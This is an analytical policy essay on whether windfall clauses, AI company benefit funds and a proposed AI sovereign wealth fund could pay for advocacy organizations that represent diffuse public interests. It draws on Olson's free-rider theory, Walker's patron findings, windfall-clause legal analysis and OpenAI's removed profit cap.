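# Windfall clauses and AI dividend funds as sponsors of public voice

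## Why widely shared interests need someone to pay for their organization

A windfall clause is a binding promise by an AI company to give away a set share of its profits if they become extremely large. An AI dividend fund is a pool of money or company shares, usually held by a state, that would make regular payments to the public from AI companies' earnings. Both proposals would spread the gains from AI beyond the owners of a few firms, and most versions would do so by paying out cash. Some of the money could instead fund organized representation, meaning lasting organizations with staff that argue, litigate, campaign or bargain for a group of people. The case for funding them starts from the old puzzle in political economy of why large groups with a great deal at stake between them often have nobody working on their behalf.

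### Olson's argument

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act for their common interest unless they are coerced or separately rewarded, even when they all agree on the goal and would all gain from reaching it. Social scientists of the 1950s and 1960s tended to assume instead that people with a common interest would band together to pursue it, much as one person pursues a private interest. Olson's reason is that political action produces public goods, which he defines as goods that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once one member has them. If a campaign lowers a tariff, for example, people who gave nothing to it enjoy the lower prices along with those who paid for it.

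Suppose a policy costs each of 100 million people $20 and earns five firms $400 million each. The public loses $2 billion and the firms gain $2 billion, so the two sides seem to have equally strong reasons to fight. Suppose also that $10 million of campaigning raises or lowers the policy's chance of passing by 50 percentage points, as the funder prefers, and that smaller sums have proportionally smaller effects.

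Any one of the five firms could pay for the entire $10 million campaign alone and still expect to gain $200 million from it. A citizen who gives $20 to the opposing side moves the odds by one in a million, which is worth one five-hundredth of a cent to that citizen. The same $20 is worth $2,000 to the public as a whole, but almost all of that goes to other people. If all 100 million people gave ten cents, the public's campaign would have its $10 million and each person could expect $10 back. But anyone can keep their ten cents without noticeably hurting the campaign, and collecting the contributions would probably cost more than they brought in.

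Olson calls a group "privileged" when at least one member gains enough to pay the full cost alone, as each of the five firms does here. He calls a group "latent" when it is so large that no member notices whether any other contributes. A diffuse interest is one shared by many people who each have too little at stake to organize alone, and those people make up a latent group.

The lobbying records Olson drew on roughly fit his theory. Of 1,247 organizations in a congressional index of lobbies from the late 1940s, 825 represented business. Many trade associations were tiny. In the metal products industry, 153 of 421 had fewer than 20 members. Olson judged that migrant farm workers, taxpayers and consumers had almost no comparable organization. But he thought business as a whole was a latent group too, and that its general associations were no stronger than the big labor or farm organizations.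 Business has the advantage on narrow questions, such as one industry's tariff or tax loophole, where a handful of firms faces millions of people who are barely paying attention.

Some large groups do organize, which Olson attributes to "selective incentives", meaning rewards only for those who join or penalties only for those who refuse. The American Medical Association gave its members help against malpractice suits and journals they needed for their work, and its political power was a by-product of these services. Unions often relied on compulsory membership. Even the state, which can appeal to patriotism and everyone's need for order, has to collect taxes.

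Read strictly, the theory predicts that members of a latent group give nothing, a claim that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". This is too strong, since plenty of people volunteer for causes whose success hardly depends on them. There is better evidence for the mechanism behind it, that people do less when they expect others to do more. Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2022), in *Political Activists as Free-Riders*, ran an experiment with 1,411 supporters of a major party in a Western European country, about eight weeks before a national election. In a survey sent out by the party, a random half of the supporters learned that 37 percent of party members planned to go canvassing. Most had expected far fewer, with a median guess of 10 percent. Those who learned that they had underestimated their peers planned about one day less of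 canvassing than the control group, which averaged four days. Data from the party's canvassing app showed that they also knocked on 38 percent fewer doors, though this estimate is imprecise, with a standard error about half its size. Supporters with strong ties to the party did not systematically cut back, which suggests that loyalty to a group can limit free-riding.

Members of a latent group also have votes, and voting takes so little effort that people do it without weighing the return. Olson conceded in a 1971 appendix that politicians seeking votes will sometimes pass laws for consumers or farm laborers who have no lobby. He still thought organization mattered a good deal, and cited the special-interest legislation that democracies keep passing.

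### Patrons

By 1980 Washington had many groups that, on Olson's account, should hardly exist. In *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, the political scientist Jack Walker (1983) studied how they paid their bills. He sent questionnaires to 913 national membership associations with an interest in public policy, taken from a standard Washington directory, and got usable answers from 564, or 62 percent (he prints 64.8, which does not match his counts). He excluded unions, corporations, and groups that worked in only one state or city.

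Walker separated groups that recruit from an occupation or industry from "citizen groups", which anyone may join. He then divided the occupational groups by whether their members worked mainly for profit-making businesses, mainly for government and nonprofit organizations, or for both. The groups' answers to his questions about money differed sharply from one type to the next.

| Type of group | Had outside money at founding | 1980 revenue from dues, publications and conferences | 1980 revenue from outside gifts and grants |
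|---|---|---|---|
| Profit sector | 34% | 89% | 3% |
| Mixed | 56% | 74% | 19% |
| Government and nonprofit sector | 60% | 63% | 24% |
| Citizen groups | 89% | 47% | 43% |

Selective incentives explained little of how the citizen groups survived. Only about 15 percent offered members insurance, and commissions and personal services brought in around 1 percent of their revenue. Most had a patron, a funder from outside the membership that pays to start or sustain the group. Among citizen groups that began after 1945, 68 percent had start-up gifts from individuals, 39 percent had foundation grants and 10 percent had government money. Some had more than one of these sources.

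Business groups also had rich backers, though less visibly. Their large members often pay far more than their share, and Walker cites dues at the US Chamber of Commerce that ranged from $100 to over $75,000. The 34 percent in the table therefore understates how much profit-sector groups rely on a few rich backers. But these backers belong to the group and share its interest, like the five firms in the example.

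The patrons also differed in how willing they were to take risks on new groups. Among groups with government support, 70 percent received it only after they were already running, compared with 36 percent of groups with individual backers. A public fund that behaved like the agencies in Walker's survey would sustain established organizations but help start few new ones. Among groups with government money, 46 percent wanted government to do more in society, compared with 21 percent of the rest. Walker took this as a sign that agencies avoid groups that do not share their political sympathies, but a single survey cannot rule out that the funding influenced the groups' views.

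Losing a patron could destroy an organization. Students for a Democratic Society, a 1960s campus movement, had more than 20,000 dues-paying members in 1966, but most of its income came from United Auto Workers grants. When the group drifted too far from the union's politics, the union stopped paying, and the group's staff and central office collapsed almost at once. Factional fighting had already weakened the organization, so the loss of funding was probably not the only cause.

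Walker concluded that the number of interest groups in the country and the mix of causes they serve depend largely on which patrons exist and how easily organizers can reach them. Without patrons, he expected the system to shrink to some unstable protest groups and small, close-knit occupational, commercial, ethnic or religious bodies. In *Resources and Agendas*, Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz (2021) argue that this matters for equality, because if citizen groups rely unusually heavily on donors and foundations, an interest without a natural membership base or a willing donor may never be represented.

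Walker could survey only groups that still existed in 1980, so he had no count of those that had failed, with or without a patron. Nownes and Neeley (1996), in *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization*, surveyed the founders of public interest groups and rejected any strong version of his thesis. They found that many such groups form at a patron's urging, but most are started by independent founders, and that free riding is not a serious obstacle at the very beginning, when the founder and a few friends do the work. Both results can be true, because a founder can have the idea, recruit the friends and still need outside money, which is what Walker's figures measure. His figures also predate the internet, and a review of later scholarship, *The Modern Legacy of Mobilizing Interest Groups in America*, singles out his findings on patrons as due for re-examination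 now that groups can mobilize people online. Online appeals lower the cost of collecting ten cents, but they do not raise the return to the person who gives it.

### Cash, services and representation

A fund meant to benefit the public can give people money, provide services for them, or pay for their representation. Alaska's oil-wealth fund has done the first two, putting $51.4 billion into dividends and state services since its first deposit in 1977, according to *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, 2026).

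Paying for representation is different from paying for cash aid or a food bank. An organization that fights a cut in food benefits doesn't give families money or food, and it has opponents. The sociologists Andrews and Edwards (2004) include opposition in their definition of advocacy organizations, whose claims would, if carried out, conflict with someone else's interests or values. The same law office can provide both services and representation. A lawyer who stops one eviction is providing a service, while a lawyer who gets the eviction rules changed for every tenant in the state is representing tenants, and landlords will have their own lawyers to oppose the change.

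Giving people cash to buy their own representation leaves Olson's reason for holding back in place, because a dividend changes what a person can afford but not what a contribution achieves. Someone with an extra $1,000 who sends $20 to the campaign in the example above still gains only one five-hundredth of a cent from that contribution, and still gets the full $20 benefit if other people's gifts win the campaign. People who enjoy giving, or feel they ought to, may give more when they have more.

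Alaska's dividend gives a rough idea of how much of such a payment people will donate. Residents who apply online can direct any part of their dividend, in steps of $25, to organizations on an approved list. According to *About Pick.Click.Give*, the program's own account, they made 37,806 gifts totaling $2.45 million in 2025, or about $65 each, when the dividend was $1,000. A bigger dividend seems to increase giving only slightly. In 2022 Alaskans received $3,284 each, more than three times the $992 of 2020, but total giving was only 6 percent higher. Applicants pledge between filing and the end of August, well before the October payment, so some may not have known how large the dividend would be.

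Little of the money goes to anything like advocacy. Pledges recorded by Pick.Click.Give. (2026) on August 1 included $168,375 for Alaska Public Media, $73,900 for the Food Bank of Alaska and $33,100 for the Alaska SPCA, an animal welfare charity, compared with $26,175 for the American Civil Liberties Union of Alaska Foundation. The list admits only charitable and educational organizations, and it bars any that make grants to nonprofits in the tax categories that cover many lobbying groups and trade associations, so the pledges don't measure how much Alaskans would give to a pure advocacy group. Still, an easy, well-advertised way to give away a dividend has produced modest sums, and donors have many other causes they want to support.

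A fund that sets money aside for representation before paying any dividends avoids the free-rider problem the way a tax does, because nobody has to volunteer to contribute. The fund also becomes a patron with the power to choose which groups survive, so who controls it matters as much as its size.

Money is only one source of political strength. Another is economic leverage, the power people have because others need their work, taxes or spending. A strike is the clearest example. If AI came to do most of the work, as some writers expect, people could lose much of that leverage, and the organizations that represent them would have to rely on votes, courts and persuasion.

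### From profits to influence

Between an AI company's profits and any gain in the public's influence lie five steps, and the money can stall at each.

1. Someone has to raise it, through a company's own promise such as a windfall clause, through public ownership of shares, or through a tax or levy.
2. Someone has to hold it. A company foundation, an independent trust and a sovereign wealth fund (an investment fund that a state owns on behalf of its public) answer to different people.
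3. Someone has to decide where it goes. That could be a legislature, a board, or the public itself, for instance through representation vouchers, credits that people can assign to an organization but cannot keep as cash.
4. Particular organizations have to receive it, and to go on serving the people they represent after they come to depend on the fund.
5. Those organizations have to change what governments and companies do. A group can have a secure budget and loyal members and still lose every fight it enters.

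## How a Windfall Clause would raise money from AI companies

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a "common good principle" that people should develop advanced AI only for the benefit of all humanity. According to the EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* entry, the same book contains the first proposal for a windfall clause. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford then worked out what such a promise would require. One of them, Cullen O'Keefe, presented the clause in a 2019 talk as a way to serve Bostrom's principle. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) gave a short version of the proposal, and a full report with the same title (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) expanded it.

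A company would sign a Windfall Clause while enormous AI profits were still a remote prospect. It would make its promise to a "distributor", an outside body that would spend the money or pass it on. O'Keefe and colleagues think the idea deserves more work but are not very confident that companies should adopt it.

### What a company would owe

A formula called the Windfall Function determines the amount due. It works like an income tax, except that the brackets are shares of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. An illustrative version has four brackets.

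| Yearly pre-tax profit, as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit within the bracket that the company pays |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Tying the brackets to world output accounts for economic growth, since a trillion dollars of profit would be less remarkable in a much larger economy. Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, so a company always keeps more when it earns more.

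In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It pays nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10 percent of its profit.

Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, made a profit equal to only about 0.06 percent of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company above the 0.1 percent threshold, the state oil company Saudi Aramco. Since then, at least one leading AI company has passed it. World output in 2025 was roughly $117 trillion, which puts the threshold at $117 billion, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, made roughly $159 billion before tax that year. Under the illustrative brackets, Alphabet would have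 owed 1 percent of the $42 billion difference, or about $420 million. These figures are rounded, and an error of $10 billion in Alphabet's profit would change the payment by $100 million. Most of the profit came from advertising and other older businesses, but the function counts profit from all sources.

Divided equally, $420 million would give each American a little over a dollar, which is negligible as income support. It would be a large budget for representation, though. The American Civil Liberties Union, one of the biggest advocacy organizations in the United States, and its foundation together spend a few hundred million dollars a year. The $420 million is also about 170 times what Alaskans gave away from their dividends in 2025.

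The 20 percent bracket begins at about $1.17 trillion of yearly profit, more than seven times what Alphabet made. But a company just below that point would owe about $10.5 billion a year at the 1 percent rate. A clause could therefore pay for a great deal of advocacy without the true windfall needed to replace lost wages.

### Why directors could lawfully sign

American directors have to act in their company's interests, and giving away hundreds of billions of dollars seems to conflict with that duty. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that courts judge a decision by what directors could reasonably expect when they made it. They concentrate on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Its courts give directors wide discretion under the "business judgment rule", and allow reasonable gifts to charity on the theory that goodwill benefits the company. In his talk, O'Keefe counted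 seven cases in which shareholders had challenged corporate giving, all of which they had lost. In one Delaware case, the court approved a settlement that included donations to a museum, worth 7 percent of the company's net income by one valuation and 15 to 17 percent by another.

A Windfall Clause could cost a company far more than that, but only if the company became extremely profitable. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to stock options. In 2005, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion. The grant was arguably reasonable at the time, because investors had valued the whole company at only $100 million earlier that year.

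*The Windfall Clause* also estimates what signing would have cost a company in 2019. It assumes a 1 percent chance that the company would owe $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onward and discounts future payments at 10 percent a year, which gives an expected cost of $649 million in present value. That is about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The estimate is somewhat low because it multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. The usual method of dividing by 1.1 gives about $1.08 billion. A very large company could still defend spending that much on goodwill with its employees, its customers and the government.

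The defense gets weaker as the windfall gets closer. If a company put its chances of a windfall at 10 percent and expected the first payment in ten years, the expected cost by the usual method would be about $207 billion. The company would struggle to persuade a court or a board that goodwill was worth that much. O'Keefe and colleagues recognize the problem and call their project time-sensitive. Their argument also relies on the law of charitable gifts, and American law does not treat organizations that mainly lobby as charities. A company that wanted to fund lobbying would have to defend it as ordinary business spending or drop it.

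### Whether the promise would bind

The clause could be made an ordinary contract if the distributor offered something in return for the pledge, such as publicizing the company's generosity. Even a promise made for nothing in return could bind the company, because American courts often enforce promises to charities, especially when someone has already acted on them. O'Keefe and colleagues think shareholders would have about three years from the signing to sue, since carrying out an existing contract does not count as a new wrong. They also expect courts to protect a distributor that had done nothing improper.

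One reason for the proposed 1 percent bracket is that a company that has been making small payments for years will find it hard to argue later that it never meant to be bound. The payments would also give the company and the distributor practice. The distributor would have to set up its procedures while little money was at stake, when people are more likely to argue about what works than about who gets the most.

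The law is less encouraging in England. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, written by a law student, argues that a company there might do better by breaking the contract than by keeping it. English courts usually award damages for what the other side lost, and they discount an uncertain loss by its probability. If they consider the chance of the loss "remote speculation", they award nothing. A judge could easily take that view of a claim that an AI company was about to earn 1 percent of world output.

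A court can sometimes order a company to keep a promise instead of paying damages. But it will not if the promise was a pure gift, or if the order would force the company to break a contract with a third party who acted in good faith. A company could therefore sell its most promising technology to an outsider before the windfall arrived, and leave the distributor with a weak claim for damages.

The student suggests several fixes, though none is foolproof. One is a panel of experts to estimate the damages. Another is a clause that promises shares instead of cash, because English courts are more willing to order the transfer of shares that the distributor could not buy elsewhere. The companion piece *England & Wales & Windfalls* lists further differences between English and Delaware law that could make enforcement difficult.

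Under Delaware law, directors may sign the clause because a windfall is so unlikely. For the same reason, an English judge may award little for an early breach. The amount due is much easier to prove once the profits have arrived, so the danger of a breach that brings little compensation is greatest in the years just before.

### Donation enmity

Companies also have to want to sign, which depends partly on who gets the money. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) studied this question in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, using a model of companies racing to build AI that would transform society. Each company starts with some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so the company with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company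 with nothing.

The model, which extends an earlier one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, measures a company's dislike of losing by its "enmity", *e*. An enmity of 0.4 means that a rival's victory is 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Bova and colleagues add "donation enmity", *d*, which measures in the same way how much a company dislikes seeing the money go to the clause's recipients. If the winner has pledged a share *t* of its profits and there is no disaster, the outcome is worth:

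- 1 − *td* to the winner
- (1 − *t*)(1 − *e*) + *t*(1 − *d*) to each loser

With a full pledge, *t* is 1 and both values become 1 − *d*. Winning is then no better than losing, so no company has a reason to cut safety, and the disaster never happens.

Suppose there is no clause, and two companies compete with an enmity of 0.5. In the base case, the winner avoids disaster about 77 percent of the time. Without a disaster, one company gets 1 and the other gets 0.5, an average of 0.75. Each company can expect 77 percent of that, or about 0.58. Both do better under a full pledge if 1 − *d* is more than 0.58, so *d*, the donation enmity, must be below about 0.42 (Bova and colleagues round this to 0.4). More competitors make the race more dangerous and the clause more attractive. With five companies, the limit under their formulas is about 0.67.

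Both results depend on every competitor signing, because the clause in the model takes effect only when all have joined. The model also assumes that companies care enough about preventing a shared disaster to give up profit.

A clause that paid for organized representation might exceed these limits. O'Keefe and colleagues note that groups funded by the clause could counter a monopoly's lobbying, which is close to what this money would be for. A company that signed would be paying people to campaign for stricter rules, higher taxes or its own breakup. If two companies had a donation enmity of 0.7 toward such groups, each would get 0.3 from a full pledge and 0.58 from no clause, so neither would sign.

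One way around this is to give critics only a small part of the money. If 99 percent went to causes with a donation enmity of 0.2, such as medical research, and 1 percent went to critics with the maximum of 1, the average would be only 0.208. But an average weighted by dollars understates how much an effective opponent can cost a company. A $10 million campaign cost the five firms in the earlier example $1 billion in expected profit, and a company that foresaw losses like that would care about the 1 percent far more than its size suggests. It could lower its donation enmity by keeping some influence over who receives the money, which O'Keefe and colleagues list as a way to win companies over. But groups chosen this way would have a reason to criticize the company less.

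Bova and colleagues also argue that early pledges are credible, because a company that learned its position in the race would still prefer its pledge to having no clause. Under their own equations, this isn't always true of the leader. A company that is far enough ahead can be completely safe without a clause, so the clause costs it money without benefiting it. This happens 56 percent of the time in the two-company base case. With a donation enmity of 0.4, the leader would be better off without a full pledge in 72 percent of cases. The companies most likely to owe money are therefore also the most likely to want to withdraw their pledges.

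### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it changed from a pure nonprofit to a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit that governed the company. O'Keefe and colleagues cited the arrangement as a precedent for the Windfall Clause.

The cap lasted six years. In May 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not now that there were many strong competitors. OpenAI removed it in a restructuring completed that October, before the company had made any profit to share. Investors and employees now hold ordinary shares with no limit on their returns, and the nonprofit received a stake in the company in place of its claim on returns above the cap.

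OpenAI renegotiated its promise rather than breaking a contract. Its own nonprofit consented, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan. A Windfall Clause would be harder to undo if the distributor were independent of the company, since it could refuse to change the terms. But even an independent distributor might be tempted to trade an uncertain claim on distant profits for something immediate, as the nonprofit did. The clause would therefore need to specify who may waive it and on what terms.

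Altman's explanation also fits a standard objection to the clause, that investors will prefer companies that have not signed. OpenAI had limited its investors' returns while its rivals had not. Bova and colleagues avoid this problem in their model by requiring everyone to sign, which is much harder to arrange in practice. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signatories could pledge shares instead of cash, and issue new investors a class of stock with a prior claim on windfall profits.

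OpenAI also had an agreement with Microsoft that depended on a distant event. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most work. Willison (2026) found in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the provision appeared to end on April 27, 2026.

Companies keep some early promises. Before Google sold shares to the public in 2004, it promised to contribute about 1 percent of its equity and profits to charitable work, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it followed through the next year. But that promise cost little and came due almost immediately. OpenAI's cap is a better test of a Windfall Clause because it limited large gains in the distant future, and the cap ended before any money was paid under it.

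### Evasion, delay and taxes

A company might try to avoid payment by moving profits to a subsidiary, or by paying them out to shareholders first. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the clause cover the whole corporate group, and they point out that a company cannot legally pay dividends out of money it needs for its debts.

The argument about selling valuable technology to a company that has not signed is less convincing. It is that the sale price would count as profit, so the seller would gain only if the buyer paid more than the technology was worth to the seller. This is true if the price is high enough to count as a windfall, but not if the company sells earlier for less. Suppose a company with little other profit owns technology with an expected value of $100 billion, of which $15 billion would eventually go to the distributor. A buyer that has not signed could offer $95 billion. Because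 that price is below the 0.1 percent line, the seller would owe nothing, and its shareholders would get $95 billion instead of an expected $85 billion.

A company with a windfall could also fight the clause. If it owed $488 billion a year, it could spend $100 billion on escaping the clause and still save far more than it spent. Each additional lawyer would help less, but a company that rich might also put pressure on legislators and judges. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the company pay the distributor's legal fees and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court. They accept that no contract can guarantee the rule of law.

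The timing is a particular problem for representation because governments may write the main rules for AI, and companies may replace much of their workforce, years before any company's profits reach 1 percent of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that they designed the clause for the extreme case and that other policies should cover the rest. For a fund that paid for advocacy, a better answer would be to raise the rate in the 1 percent bracket or start that bracket at a lower level of profit. With a 5 percent rate in that bracket, Alphabet would have owed about $2.1 billion for 2025. But higher early payments also raise the expected cost of signing, and the clause is lawful and attractive to companies because that cost is low.

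Many people would rather tax the windfall. A tax does not depend on a company's consent, governments have strong powers to collect it, and voters can remove the officials who spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues concede most of this and say that a clause should not stop any government from taxing the same profits. They argue that a clause can start sooner because it needs the agreement of a few companies rather than a political majority. Companies might also prefer a clause because they get no credit for paying taxes.

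Their other argument is that governments spend mostly on their own citizens, while a distributor could spend anywhere, which matters for people in countries with no large AI company to tax. But a compulsory tax has one clear advantage for an organization that represents the public against AI companies, because companies that dislike the recipients cannot opt out.

In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, the pseudonymous writer Larks (2023) objects that the clause would mainly benefit the managers of AI companies. Larks argues that executives would gain influence over money that would otherwise have gone to shareholders, giving them more power and a stronger reason to race. Having an independent body distribute the money would address much of this concern, but the objection seems stronger if the company keeps more control over the spending.

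### Whether any company has signed

No major AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. O'Keefe said in 2019 that his group had pitched it informally at a few places and heard generally positive reactions. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all promising to benefit humanity, but these are broad statements of purpose with no amount or date.

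Anthropic has come closest to adopting a Windfall Clause. In October 2026 it said it would put 5 percent of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if its stockholders approve. *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, by Sultan and Shah, reports that the board could give the fund another 2 percent of the shares for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. Investors had valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year, which would make the first 5 percent worth almost $50 billion. Under the illustrative Windfall Function, Anthropic would owe nothing until it earned about $117 billion a year.

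The fund would provide more money, and sooner, than a Windfall Clause, but it would give outsiders less control over that money. It would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic. According to Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*, this legal form has weaker disclosure rules than a charitable foundation and no minimum rate of spending. Anthropic has not yet announced who will govern the fund or benefit from it. It has ruled out lobbying and political contributions, which are among the main activities of advocacy organizations. The announcement did not mention lawsuits or community organizing, so Anthropic could still decide to fund them.

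## Public funds that would own shares in AI companies

A government that takes shares in a company by law can decide who will control them, whereas a company that gives away its own shares, as Anthropic plans to, can make that decision itself. The most detailed plan for a government to take shares is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026. It would put half of every large AI company's shares, with their voting rights, into a sovereign wealth fund.

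### How the fund would get its shares

Companies would pay the levy in new stock instead of cash. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would then own half of it. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the business. The Treasury would receive each class of stock in proportion, including the shares with extra votes that let some founders control their companies, so a founder with 60 percent of the votes would have 30 percent afterward.

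Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but whenever a company issued more shares, for example to pay its staff, it would owe the government an equal number.

The levy would cover any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, the hardware inside them, advanced robotics or large AI models. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them. *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (Axios, 2026) lists several practical problems, starting with the large number of companies that might qualify.

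Sanders's office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at the valuations of the time, which implies that the companies would be worth about $14 trillion altogether. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion, so the fund's half of both would be worth less than $1 trillion. Most of the rest of the $7 trillion would presumably come from chipmakers and cloud companies.

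Companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional, according to *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who proposed an equity tax before Sanders wrote his bill, defend it in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. They cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to reseed Chesapeake oyster beds. The case helps show that a tax need not be in cash. But the shells gave Maryland no control over the oyster business, and a court could treat a levy that takes half the votes in a company differently.

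### Who would vote the shares

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing each from a congressional leader's list. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists for the chair and for the members representing labor, AI expertise and public safety. The Speaker of the House would supply the lists for the vice-chair and for the experts in privacy and in managing large funds. No more than four members could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance.

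Strict conflict-of-interest rules would bar commissioners from owning shares in the companies, from having worked for one in the previous two years, and from joining one in the following five. But no membership organization would choose a commissioner. Politicians would choose even the person who holds the labor seat, and unions would have no formal part in the decision.

The commission would have to promote five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would elect as many directors to each company's board as its votes allowed, and those directors could pursue the five goals even at the expense of profits. The commission would publish its voting record every quarter.

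With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any proposal that needs a majority, and with one more share it could pass such a proposal alone. But shareholders mostly vote on directors, mergers and charter changes, while managers and boards decide when to release a model or cut staff. Sanders's promise that the commission would block harmful decisions therefore depends mainly on the directors it elects. If those directors held half the seats, they could deadlock a board but could not run the company on their own.

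Sanders also wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but the Senate bill makes that harder by barring the commission from using its votes to coordinate the competitive conduct of rival companies. Slowing all the developers together would probably break this rule, and slowing only one could let the others pull ahead. A law that applied to every developer would avoid the problem, but somebody would have to lobby for it and Congress would have to pass it.

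### What the fund could pay for

The bill would authorize Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year, minus running costs, but Congress would still have to pass a spending law to release the money. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million Americans. The money could go to direct payments, health care, education, housing and a healthy environment. The bill sets nothing aside for organized representation, and none of the listed uses clearly covers it. Congress might be able to fund a tenants' group under housing, but funding a group that campaigns on AI safety would be hard to justify under any of the listed uses.

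If Congress reserved 1 percent of the payout for representation, groups would receive $3.5 billion a year, and each person's payment would fall by about $10. That is about four-fifths of the roughly $4.4 billion in reported federal lobbying spending in 2024, according to the research group OpenSecrets. The comparison is imperfect because the lobbying total leaves out most advertising, lawsuits and local organizing, some of which the representation money would have to cover. The $3.5 billion is also more than eight times what Alphabet would have owed for 2025 under the illustrative Windfall Function.

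The $350 billion payout is the weak point. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, the newsletter writer Cameron (2026) notes that technology companies reinvest most of their profits, and that a 5 percent payout is about ten times the cash yield of a typical technology stock. At a yield of 0.5 percent, the fund would receive $35 billion a year, or about $100 per person. It could sell shares to make up the difference, but it would lose the votes attached to them. Cameron concludes that the government cannot keep both the influence and the money for long.

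Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that such a large holder could sell shares regularly without losing influence, or borrow against them. This seems right for the first few years. But if the fund sold 4.5 percent of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 50 percent to about 32 percent in a decade, not counting any new shares it received. It would probably remain the largest shareholder in most of the companies, but it could no longer be sure of blocking anything alone.

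The fund could pay for a great deal of advocacy and still keep every vote, though it could not pay everyone $1,000 while doing so. The $3.5 billion for advocacy is only 0.05 percent of the fund, and even a 0.5 percent yield would cover it ten times over. If Congress instead reserved 1 percent of whatever cash came in, the groups would get only $350 million at that yield.

Both figures also assume that the fund is worth $7 trillion. Cameron doubts that the companies would keep their value after the government took a half stake in them with the stated aim of slowing them down. If their share prices fell by half, all of these sums would halve too.

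### Voting shares and paying organizations

The fund's votes and a budget for representation would give the public different kinds of voice. Directors elected by the commission would see internal plans that outsiders never see, and could object before a decision was final. They would not need a new law to act. But they could only influence companies in the fund, and many decisions that hurt workers would happen elsewhere. If an insurer bought an AI system and dismissed its claims staff, a vote at the company that made the system would do little for those workers. But a union could bargain with the insurer, and an advocacy group could press for a law on severance pay.

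A commission must also vote each block of shares one way, even though members of the public disagree. A warehouse worker may want slower automation, while a patient may want faster drug discovery. The commission would have to weigh their interests against each other, whereas separate organizations could argue fully for each.

Organizations could watch the commission too. Most citizens wouldn't study its voting records because of Olson's free-rider problem, but a group with paid staff could. So funded organizations would still have plenty to do if the fund voted its shares.

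Some would rather give the shares to individuals. The investor Scott Stanford complains in *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches* that the plans all leave the government owning the equity. But people with tiny holdings have little reason to study how to vote their shares. If their accounts held index funds, the fund managers would cast the votes.

### Rival proposals

Four other proposals, or sets of proposals, would share AI's gains more widely, but they are much vaguer about who would be in charge.

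| Proposal | What the public would get | Who would appoint the managers |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Half of each large AI company, with votes | The president, from congressional leaders' lists, with Senate consent |
| OpenAI | A fund with a broad mix of investments, possibly seeded with 5% of each leading lab | Left open |
| Amodei | Income support or capital accounts, paid for by taxes | No public shareholding fund to manage |
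| Trump | Possible stakes in individual companies | No published plan |
| Byrne | Fees, royalties and stakes in return for public resources | Left open in his *Progress* article |

None of them reserves money for organized representation.

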